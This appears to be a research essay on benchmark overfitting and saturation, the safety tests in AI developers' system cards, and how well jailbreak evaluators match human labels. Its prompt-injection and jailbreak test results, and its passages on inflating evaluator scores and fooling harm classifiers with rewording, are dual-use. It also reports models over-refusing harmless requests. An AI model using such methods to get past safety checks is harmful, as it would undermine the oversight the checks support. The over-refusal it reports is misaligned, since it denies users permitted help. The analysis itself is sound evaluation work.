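Better models, which were generally newer, tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. This pattern doesn't fit overfitting, which should have hurt newer models most because they had more rounds of tuning behind them. Rankings also largely held. The ImageNet leader fell only to third place, and AlexNet, a famous early model, stayed 64th.

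Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of images, all correctly labelled. A seemingly minor choice about which images to include moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test when they chose the images that the most labellers had matched to the category, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original set's level of agreement.

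The experiment does not rule out some overfitting. Recht and colleagues note that reusing the test set might have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. A harder test can also spread strong and weak models further apart, which might hide some extra overfitting among newer models.

Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning contests, divides each test set, usually at random, into a public part used for scores during the contest and a private part used to decide the winner. A random split should make the two parts equally difficult, which avoids the problem of harder items. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions. In the 34 scored by simple accuracy, the average gaps were mostly between −2 and +2 points and roughly centred on zero. Any overfitting among the top submissions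 was typically worth less than one point.

Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps. Three had small test sets, with 90, 209 and 400 public items, and the other two had splits that weren't properly random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

Small sets did not always fail, however. Roelofs and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 competition with only 300 public items and 1,634 submissions, and it isn't among the five outliers. For the competition with the most submissions among the 34, the paper reports 249,344 public items in the main text but 696 in the appendix. If the appendix is right, a set not much larger than HarmBench's validation set showed little sign of overfitting after 35,247 submissions.

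### Why the worst case is rare

One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that a typical pair was right or wrong together on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. If two models make nearly the same mistakes, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy will overstate the other's by about as much, so testing both adds little chance of a lucky high score. By their calculation, this similarity lets researchers test at least four times as many models, chosen in advance, with the same confidence in the scores.

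Test sets with more categories are also harder to overfit. The coin-toss method reverses bad submissions, which works because a wrong label in a two-label test reveals the right one. On ImageNet, a wrong label leaves 999 possibilities. Feldman and colleagues prove that, over a wide range, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of categories. Their best deliberate attempt to overfit ImageNet gained only about 3 points from 5,000 submissions, even using a good model's predictions.

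Researchers' habits may also protect them. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who checks only whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect running the Ladder. The coin-toss contestant instead extracts information from every failure. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments above don't show how much each contributes.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

Fresh test sets show the combined effect of test-set reuse by many research groups over many years. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (October 2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured what a single developer gains by openly tuning on the test set. They trained 30 versions of each model design with random hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. They then picked the best version twice, once by its score on a separate validation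 set and once by its score on the test set. The gain is the difference between the two winners' test scores. They repeated this 30 times with new data splits for eight designs on each of five benchmarks, training 36,000 models in all.

| Benchmark | Test items per run | Average gain, by design (points) | Runs with no gain | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48.3% | None |
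| CoLA (grammar) | about 1,763 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 20.0% | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | about 750 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12.9% | One neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D (simple signals) | about 736 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41.2% | None |
| RTE (logical entailment) | about 509 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 25.8% | None |

The gains were statistically significant for all 40 combinations of design and benchmark, which was nearly guaranteed because the version with the best test score can never do worse on the test than another version from the same 30. But in 35 of the 40, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repeated runs. The gain also did not carry over to new data. On the fresh CIFAR-10 images from Recht and colleagues, the versions chosen in the two ways averaged 86.16% and 86.12%.

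RTE, MRPC and CoLA have two labels each, and RTE's test sets are close in size to those used for safety evaluators. If 30 equally good versions made independent errors on 509 items, picking the best by test score would inflate the score by about 4 points at RTE's typical accuracy. The actual gain was 1.3 to 2.8 points, which is consistent with the idea that similarity between models limits the inflation from test-set reuse.

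Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should be free to tune on the test set if they report it openly, because rankings barely change when everyone does it. But rankings do change when only some researchers tune this way. On RTE, the top two designs scored 73.62% and 73.08% under proper tuning. If only the second had been tuned on the test set, it would have scored 74.65% and ranked first. The study is also limited to one round of random search, in which no result guides the next trial. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that overfitting could be worse with methods that learn from earlier trials, or when many groups use the same test set for years.

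### Which protections safety evaluators keep

None of these experiments tested safety evaluators, so applying them here is a matter of inference.

Similarity among safety evaluators probably also limits overfitting to a reused test set. Many evaluators run on the same few language models, and some learn from one another, as the HarmBench classifier did from GPT-4. Their errors are therefore likely to overlap, which should make it harder for one to score well by chance. But overlapping errors can also reflect shared misunderstandings of what counts as harmful.

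Most safety sets need only a yes or no, so they lose the protection that many categories provide. High accuracy doesn't restore it. Feldman and colleagues suggest applying the theory only to the items that are hard to classify. Suppose an evaluator is right on 270 clear-cut replies out of 300 and does no better than guessing on the other 30. Its true accuracy on similar replies is 95%. A developer who knew which 30 were difficult could run the coin-toss method on those alone and get about 28 right with 100 submissions. The score would rise to 99.3%, with no improvement on new replies. An honest developer wouldn't do this, but could do a milder version of it by repeatedly rewording the evaluator's instructions until the borderline cases come out right.

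The largest of the three human-labelled sets described earlier has 596 items, far below the suggested 10,000. Developers of safety evaluators may also see much more than a Kaggle contestant does. Anyone who holds the labels can read each mistake, which is more informative than an overall score, and write a rule to fix it. The reusable holdout and the Ladder can't help then, since both depend on someone keeping the labels hidden. Keeping only improvements also offers less protection if the developer has studied the failures before discarding them.

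I would expect the stability of rankings to be weaker here as well.

Rankings held in the tuning study because every design was treated the same way. But a team that proposes a safety evaluator usually knows its own test set well and may have adjusted the evaluator to it, while rival evaluators are run as released. Even a small advantage like this could decide first place when the top evaluators are a point or two apart.

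Even if rankings were stable, correcting an attack success rate would require the evaluator's actual error rates. Tuning on the labelled set could make the false positive rate look lower than it is, and when few responses are harmful, even a small underestimate badly distorts the corrected rate.

Fresh items are the natural check for inflated scores, but the ImageNet result suggests that a guard model may score lower on new prompts just because they are harder. Randomly splitting one set of items into public and private halves, as Kaggle does, removes that doubt, provided the developer never sees the private half. For an evaluator with a true accuracy of about 95%, an 80% chance of detecting two points of inflation requires roughly 1,900 labelled items in each half, several times more than any of the three sets contains.

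## Which benchmarks have saturated: leaderboards and developers' safety reports

By one measure, about half of 60 popular language-model benchmarks no longer separate the best models. That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula, and only one of the 60 is a safety benchmark. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models give better evidence on safety tests. Both companies have replaced tests because their models scored too close to 100%, and some of the replacements saturated within months.

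### An index of saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, began with the benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They added others from the research literature and kept text-based ones with clear scoring and a current leaderboard. For each benchmark, they compared the scores of the first and fifth models:

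R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and m is the effective number of test items. The denominator is the standard error of the gap between the scores, so R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index S equals 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap widens. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. By that standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them very highly.

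Ordinary sampling theory would set m to the number of items, n, but the default here is √n. The benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and setting m to n would make the largest seem to have almost no noise.

Suppose the best of five safety evaluators agrees with the human labels on 98% of 400 items, and the fifth on 95%. With √400 = 20 effective items, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, R is 0.52 and S is 0.76, which counts as high saturation. With all 400 items, the same scores give a standard error of 1.3 points, an R of 2.3 and an S of 0.005, which falls in the lowest of the paper's five bins.

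### How many benchmarks are really saturated

Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters by using the full test size for all 60 benchmarks. The ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same bin. The survey therefore ranks benchmarks by saturation fairly well but doesn't reliably show how many are saturated.

The paper gives full figures for five benchmarks, and the last column below recalculates the index for each with the full test size.

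| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | S with √n | S with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

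Using n can only lower the index, so 29 is close to the most this method could find. A 400-item benchmark would need a default score of at least 0.98 to stay above 0.7.

The square root has no basis in sampling theory, and it makes an 11.4-point gap on 2,500 questions look like little more than one standard error. But the 0.7 cutoff doesn't suit the full number of questions either, because a gap passes the usual 95% significance test when R exceeds 1.96, and S is then only 0.02. By that test, with all the questions counted, the top five models still can't be told apart on LiveBench and Math-500, but they can on the other three benchmarks. A paired comparison of the models' errors might separate more of the models.

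The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. LiveBench, a case of stagnation, has the highest index in the table although its top models score only about 79%. For the same gap between scores, the index is higher in the middle of the scale, where sampling error is largest. On 400 items, a three-point gap gives an index of 0.96 for scores of 53% and 50%, compared with 0.76 for 98% and 95%. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore have plenty of room for higher scores.

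### Age, size and hidden test data

Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included several other properties.

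Age could matter because of contamination, adaptive overfitting or real progress, and the survey can't separate these explanations. Size matters partly because of how the index is calculated. If two models score 98% and 95%, S falls from 0.76 to 0.26 when the test grows from 400 items to 10,000, even though the scores are the same. The finding is still useful in practice, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

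Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private test data. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share of private benchmarks that are saturated would run from about 15% to 85%.

Saturation is also a poor measure of what keeping a test hidden achieves, because scores on a hidden test will approach the ceiling too if models truly improve. A score of 98% on a hidden test can still be more trustworthy than the same score on a public one.

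Benchmarks that experts had written or selected were less saturated than others of similar age. However, the survey's crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so age may still explain some of the difference.

### One safety benchmark in sixty

The only safety benchmark in the survey is AIR-Bench 2024, which takes its risk categories from regulations and company policies. The survey also includes two closely related benchmarks, TruthfulQA and RewardBench, which tests the models that score other models' answers during training. It omits HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and the human-labelled sets for testing safety evaluators. Half of the sample is saturated, but with so few safety benchmarks in it, that is not a good reason to assume the same of safety benchmarks in general.

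Applying the index to safety tests would also require accounting for the evaluator's mistakes. The formula counts only noise from the limited number of items, and Akhtar and colleagues say that tests with a model as judge need their own uncertainty estimates. Evaluator errors can even create a false ceiling: with the HarmBench classifier's 16% false positive rate, perfectly safe target models would all score around 84%, which would look like stagnation even though no model could score higher.

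### Tests that OpenAI retired

Developers usually publish a system card, a report on capabilities and safety, with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company's recent models were almost perfect on its standard test of requests for disallowed content. The test was no longer useful for detecting small changes, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing the results.

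Its replacement was the Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations that resemble real use, cover several languages and mostly run to several turns. The new test left room for models' scores to differ. The older o4-mini scored only 0.724 out of 1 on threatening hate content. GPT-5's faster version did significantly worse than GPT-4o in that category and in one category of sexual content, although OpenAI's researchers judged the sexual-content failures to be of low severity.

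The same card includes a jailbreak test based on StrongREJECT, on which the slower reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, scored between 0.995 and 0.999 in four categories. OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into requests from its own refusal test and used its own graders, so these are not scores on the published StrongREJECT benchmark. The scores show that known attacks rarely worked on this model, but they are weak evidence about new attacks.

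A year later, OpenAI retired two more tests as saturated. Both measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or email. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) instead reports results on newer tests that use automated attackers, which the company had introduced only one generation earlier, with GPT-5.6. Astra's success rate against hidden instructions was 99.79%, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. Astra scored 99.99% on the test of whether users could override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI called that test saturated too.

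OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which also produced the newer tests. Astra may have become robust to prompt injection in general, or just especially good at resisting GPT-Red. An outside test points to some remaining weakness. On 1,810 attacks selected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This implies an average success rate of at least 0.57% per attempt (8.5% / 15), more than twice the 0.21% failure rate on OpenAI's own test, even though Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards switched on. The two tests differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but Astra clearly has more room to improve than its internal score would indicate.

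Another test in the card seems to have reached its limit far below 100%. On HealthBench, which covers health advice, five OpenAI models scored between 55.8 and 58.3 out of 100. OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling for leading models, and recommends a newer version for clinicians, on which the same five models scored between 51.8 and 64.7. Improvements on the newer version also predicted improvements on other held-out tests much better, which is a more useful reason to prefer a benchmark than room for higher scores.

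Testing on new items can also reveal inflated scores. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family, scored 81.7% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. On an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, it succeeded at most 5.5% of the time. OpenAI suspects that exposure to older flaws in training inflated the ExploitBench results. The two versions may differ in difficulty and scoring, so this exposure may not explain the whole gap. Astra scored 31.5% on the newer version, which still clearly separates the two models.

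### A jailbreak set with a held-out attacker

For Astra, OpenAI also assembled a new fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacker models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose prompts OpenAI had also used in training, and half from one that had supplied no training data.

The split tests whether robustness carries over to the held-out half. If Astra had only learned to recognise the training attacker's style, it should do much worse there. The card's table combines the scores for the two halves, so readers can't compare them directly, but they can calculate the lowest score Astra could have on the held-out half. That score occurs if Astra refused every prompt from the training attacker, so that all its failures were in the held-out half. If the halves are equal in size, it is twice the combined score minus 100%.

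| Category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Lowest possible Astra score on held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

In four of the five categories, Astra must have resisted at least 89% of the prompts from the unfamiliar attacker in this sample. This is good evidence that its robustness extends beyond the attacker it trained against. In cybersecurity, the combined score is low enough that Astra's scores against the two attackers could differ by up to 17 points. The confidence intervals suggest about 400 prompts per category, or 200 per attacker. With so few prompts, two scores near the ceiling would have to differ by roughly five points for the comparison to be reliable.

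How much the result generalises depends on how different the attackers are. Two models from one company, with similar instructions and targets, may produce similar prompts. Both wrote their prompts to defeat older models, so neither half tests what an attacker could do by studying Astra itself. OpenAI ran a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns, and Astra improved on earlier models there too. The grader could also miss the same kind of harmful response in both halves, and comparing the halves would not reveal the mistake.

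The rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's scores to Astra's overstates the improvement, because the prompts were chosen for their success against earlier models. If two equally robust models each fail on 10% of prompts, independently of each other, a tester who keeps only the prompts that the first model failed on will measure 0% robustness for that model and 90% for the second. The effect is smaller for real models because they share many weaknesses. OpenAI says low scores for the older models are to be expected. The Production Benchmarks have a milder version of the problem, since OpenAI built them around cases its existing models handled badly.

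The jailbreak set is more useful for comparing newer models. In the high-risk biology category, Astra scored 97.3%, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and the smaller GPT-6 Luna 73.8%. Astra is close to the maximum score, but the set still distinguishes it from models that OpenAI released in the same month.

### Anthropic's harder prompts

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to fix saturation by making its prompts harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a baseline test of 6,000 handwritten prompts. Opus 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.64% of harmful requests in seven languages, and Opus 4.5 to 99.69%. Anthropic kept the test because it could still detect when a model had clearly got worse.

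For the harder version, Anthropic used AI to generate 140,000 prompts, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests in each of 14 policy areas. It made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones academic framing or elaborate justifications. The new prompts are all in English, so the table uses the English results from the baseline test.

| Model | Harmless response to harmful request: baseline | Harder set | Refusal of harmless request: baseline | Harder set |
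|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Scores on the harmful requests changed by no more than 0.4 points after the rewording, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the new set, which was meant to be harder. The comparison is not exact because the baseline test also included explosives, a category missing from the new one.

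On harmless requests, by contrast, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 refused the fewest on the baseline test and the most on the harder one. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a detailed explanation as an attempt to seem legitimate, even when the question was harmless. Its near-perfect baseline score hid this weakness because the test contained too few prompts that would trigger it. But Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of the harder set when Anthropic published it.

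A large test can also detect differences that don't matter. Opus 4.5 beat Opus 4.6 by 0.10 points on the harder harmful requests. With so many prompts, the difference was statistically significant, but Anthropic's review of the responses found no meaningful difference in safety. The default index from Akhtar and colleagues would be about 0.98 for these two scores, which indicates very high saturation. That result is more sensible than a significance test's, but only because the square root in the index discards most of the sample size. A better approach is to decide in advance how large a difference would matter.

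In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests on the baseline test, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed almost all of the difference to a newly added category on illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

The arithmetic supports this. The revised test had about 16 categories, so if they carry equal weight, a difference of 20 points or a little more in one category lowers the average by about 1.3 points, close to the observed drop of 1.43. Results on the harder set, which lacked the new category, also support it, because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 scored almost the same there (99.14% and 99.19%).

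A model can therefore average near the ceiling and still fail often on a topic the test leaves out. Adding a category separated these two models more than making the existing prompts less explicit did. By then the harder set was saturated, with the three newest models scoring between 99.14% and 99.27% on harmful requests and refusing no more than 0.16% of harmless ones.

Longer conversations also revealed differences between models on suicide and self-harm, a topic that was far from solved even though the single-request test was saturated. On single requests, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 99.41%, 99.48% and 99.58% of the time. In conversations of several turns, they responded appropriately 64%, 76% and 94% of the time. The margins of error on the conversations are wide, between 7 and 14 points, but Anthropic found the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview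 statistically significant.

The same pattern may be continuing. In its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless responses to single requests. In a new set of multi-turn tests on election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

### What is missing: checks on the graders

All these scores depend on automated graders, and the card sections on the GPT-5, Astra, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview tests do not report how often the safety graders agree with people. OpenAI did report that people agreed with a different grader, which checks facts, on 75% of claims. When researchers examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. For Astra, OpenAI tested its misuse monitor, a guard model, on examples that experts in biology and cybersecurity had checked.

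A grader that marks 99.5% of responses as safe can wrongly flag at most 0.5% of them, but it could be missing many unsafe ones. If every flag were correct but the grader caught only one in five unsafe responses, the true unsafe rate would be 2.5% instead of 0.5%.

Comparisons near the ceiling are even less reliable, because a grader's error rates can differ between models. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.10 points over Opus 4.6 on the harder set amounts to one response in a thousand, so it could arise if the grader wrongly flagged a few extra Opus 4.6 responses because of their style. To rule that out, people would have to label a sample of both models' responses, including many that the grader had passed as safe.

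## Evaluators checked again against human labels

Since early 2025, several teams have tested existing safety evaluators against human labels, and their results seem to conflict. One evaluator agreed with people on 98.5% of responses in one study, while four well-known evaluators did little better than chance in another. Much of the difference comes from which responses people labelled. The results also depend on the share of harmful responses, the definition of harm and the judging model.

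### Six evaluators on two published sets

In September 2026, Mu tested six evaluators on JailbreakQR and JailMeter-Eva, the sets of 400 and 330 responses described earlier. Mu ran HarmBench's trained classifier as released. The other five (JADES, JailMeter, and the evaluators from StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar) use a general chat model as the judge. Mu used the same model for all five, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model modified to refuse less often, so that differences in their results would come from their procedures.

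JADES, which splits a request into sub-questions, came first on both sets, with 92.3% agreement on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva. StrongREJECT's rubric came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%, and HarmBench's classifier was third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. The JailbreakBench and JailbreakRadar evaluators, which prompt the model for one overall verdict, did clearly worse. Mu concludes that adding structure to judging helps. HarmBench's classifier also gives a single verdict, so its result suggests that training can help too.

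JailMeter-Eva makes weak evaluators look better than they are, because calling every attack a failure already scores 77.9%. Mu's percentages convert into these counts:

| Evaluator | Agreement | Successes caught (of 73) | Failures wrongly flagged (of 257) | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 95.2% | 67 | 10 | 23.3% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 93.0% | 65 | 15 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 55 | 30 | 25.8% |
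| "Failed" every time | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

JailbreakBench is 85.5% accurate, but that is only 25 more correct verdicts than labeling every attack a failure would give. JADES gets 57 more right, out of a possible 73. All three evaluators report an attack success rate fairly close to the true 22.1%. JailbreakBench's rate is close partly by luck, because its 18 missed successes offset more than half of its 30 false alarms.

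JADES may have had an advantage on JailbreakQR because the same team built both, so its result on JailMeter-Eva is more convincing. JailMeter shows no sign of such an advantage, since it ranked no higher than fourth on the set that Huang and colleagues built alongside it, although it might have done better with a different judging model.

### JADES at 98.5% and at 92.3%

In the 2025 paper that introduced JADES and JailbreakQR, Chu and colleagues report agreement of 98.5%, or 6 errors in 400 responses. Mu's figure of 92.3% means 31 errors. Both tests used the same rules for turning scores and human labels into a yes or no, but they differed in other ways:

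| | Chu and colleagues | Mu |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The makers of JADES | An independent researcher |
| Judging model | GPT-4o | Qwen3.8-27B, modified to refuse less |
| Temperature | 0 | 1.0 |
| Responses with a positive human label | 255 | About 211 |
| Responses JADES flagged | 253 | About 202 |

Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At 1.0, JADES might give a different verdict on the same response in a second run.

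The change of judging model could explain the whole drop. When Chu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 in most of the system, agreement between the two versions was 0.86 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts, which corresponds to different verdicts on 7% of responses. If a switch to Qwen changed about as many verdicts, mostly for the worse, it would cause a drop like the one in Mu's test.

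The labels seem to differ as well. Mu reports an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 92.5%, but with 255 positive labels and 31 errors, F1 would be at least 93.5%. Mu's agreement, F1 and false positive rate are consistent with about 211 positive labels and about 202 responses flagged by JADES. The last two figures in the table come from this calculation. A stricter judging model could explain why there were fewer flags, but not why there were fewer positive labels. Both fell by about 50, which might happen if Mu used a different sample or a revised version of the set. One of the published percentages could also be wrong.

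The drop is therefore not a clean measure of how far Chu and colleagues had fitted JADES to their own test set. Still, JADES's lead over its nearest rival shrank from almost ten points in their test to less than three in Mu's. Part of that change may be because Chu and colleagues used StrongREJECT's trained scorer, while Mu used its rubric.

### When people label only the flagged responses

The near-chance results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Schwinn and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, ran five kinds of attack on four open models and collected 6,642 human labels. They then tested four evaluators, including HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset of 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for each combination of attack and target model. Overall, the evaluators agreed with the human labels about 51% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

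Poor labels are unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores. The researchers reviewed 90 of the labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful, so evaluators should be able to score far above 59%.

How the researchers chose the responses matters much more. Some attacks involve thousands of attempts at one request, most of which produce refusals or irrelevant text. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues first ran StrongREJECT's trained evaluator, then had people label only the responses it flagged as harmful.

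One evaluator had therefore already wrongly flagged every harmless response in the sample, so other evaluators with similar weaknesses will do badly on that sample. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. Two evaluators each catch 90 of the harmful responses and wrongly flag 90 of the harmless ones, including 63 that both flag. People label only the responses the first evaluator flagged, and the researchers use those labels to test the second.

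| | All responses | Flagged by the first evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmful, and the second evaluator flags it | 90 | 84 |
| Harmless | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless, and the second evaluator passes it | 810 | 27 |
| Second evaluator's agreement with people | 90% | 62% |

If the two evaluators' errors were independent, the second would score 90% in both columns. The near-chance results therefore suggest that the four evaluators share many of StrongREJECT's mistakes.

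StrongREJECT's evaluator would score 50% on the balanced subset because it flagged every response. Another evaluator that scores 50% might also be flagging nearly everything, in which case a stricter threshold could help. Schwinn and colleagues checked this by measuring how often an evaluator gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one. For the JailJudge evaluator, the figure was between 48% and 64% on one target model's responses, depending on the attack, so no threshold could make it accurate on them.

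These results measure how well evaluators separate real successes from convincing failures. Most ordinary responses are easier to judge, so the results don't estimate accuracy on those. They still matter for attack success rates, because convincing failures inflate those rates.

The paper's figures conflict on how many of the flagged responses were harmful. Schwinn and colleagues count 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but describe the harmful ones as 78% of the total and the harmless ones as 22%. The percentages are probably swapped, with 78% harmless, because that matches the counts and the paper's statement that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises. The total of 6,642 is more certain. One passage has 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642, and the version on the ICML conference site gives the same total.

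On this reading, only 22% of the responses StrongREJECT's evaluator flagged were harmful. In Mu's test on JailMeter-Eva, 81% of the responses StrongREJECT's rubric flagged were real successes. The two tests used different versions of the evaluator, but a difference in how often attempts succeeded could produce a gap this large by itself. In Mu's test, the rubric flagged 89% of successes and 5.8% of failures. If only 2% of attempts had succeeded, the same error rates would give a precision of 24%.

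### One set of responses, four attack success rates

Gao compared four evaluators on the same 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set. One was HarmBench's classifier, and the other three were small chat models that answered "yes" or "no" to a short question about each response. The last column is calculated from Gao's precision and recall figures. The attack success rate was about 45% according to the human labels.

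| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 90.1% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 77.2% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 62.1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 57.1% | 3% |

A researcher could conclude from the same responses that attacks usually work or that they almost never do, depending on the evaluator. The classifier flags too many responses as harmful, while the chat models miss too many that are. Qwen2.5-3B has high precision because it flagged only about 18 responses, 16 of them correctly, but it missed more than 250 other harmful ones. Its agreement with the human labels is barely above the 55% it would get by calling every response harmless.

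Gao recommends choosing a dedicated classifier over a prompted chat model. The experiment only weakly supports that advice in general, because the chat models were small, Gao did not tune their instructions, and HarmBench's developers had used these same human labels in building their classifier. In Mu's comparison, which used a larger judging model, two prompted methods did better than the classifier on both sets.

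### Sensitivity to style

An evaluator can agree with human labels because it recognises harm or because it recognises a writing style that usually accompanies harm. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses from JailbreakBench's labelled set, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them in three styles while keeping the meaning. New human labels matched the old ones for 100%, 99% and 100% of the responses in the three styles.

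The evaluators' verdicts were less stable. In one style, HarmBench's classifier missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%. ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, missed 70%, up from 50%, and WildGuard, another open guard model, missed 12%, up from 2%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but raised more false alarms. Another style slightly improved every evaluator's agreement with people.

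For HarmBench's classifier, the least favourable style would lower the reported attack success rate from 55% to 39%, although people still labelled half of the responses harmful. WildGuard's agreement with human labels fell only from 93% to 91%, because fewer false alarms partly offset its additional misses. With only 50 harmful responses, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but HarmBench's classifier missed 12 more than before.

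Deliberately manipulating a response can also change an evaluator's verdict without changing the harmful content, even if the evaluator scores well on ordinary responses.

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 general models on a different task, in which an evaluator reads two responses and decides which is safer or calls a tie. Three people labelled each of the 2,303 pairs. The models agreed with the majority of people 62% to 71% of the time, and none reached 60% on self-harm. The annotators had received more detailed guidance on safety than the models, which may explain part of the disagreement.

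The researchers then paired each response with a copy that differed only in a superficial feature unrelated to safety. The correct answer was always a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always judged one kind of altered copy to be safer than the original. In a more realistic test, they compared two target models and altered all the responses from one of them. This changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses changed it by up to 29 points.

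Larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller models from the same family, but they weren't consistently less sensitive to superficial features. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain how an ordinary test could miss this sensitivity. If 80% of the safe responses in a labelled set share stock wording, an evaluator that has learned only that wording will agree with people most of the time, but it will fail on a set where safe responses use different words.

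They also tried panels of several models. The best panel had three members, chosen partly because they had opposing biases. It was less sensitive to superficial features than most single models, but those features still affected its verdicts.

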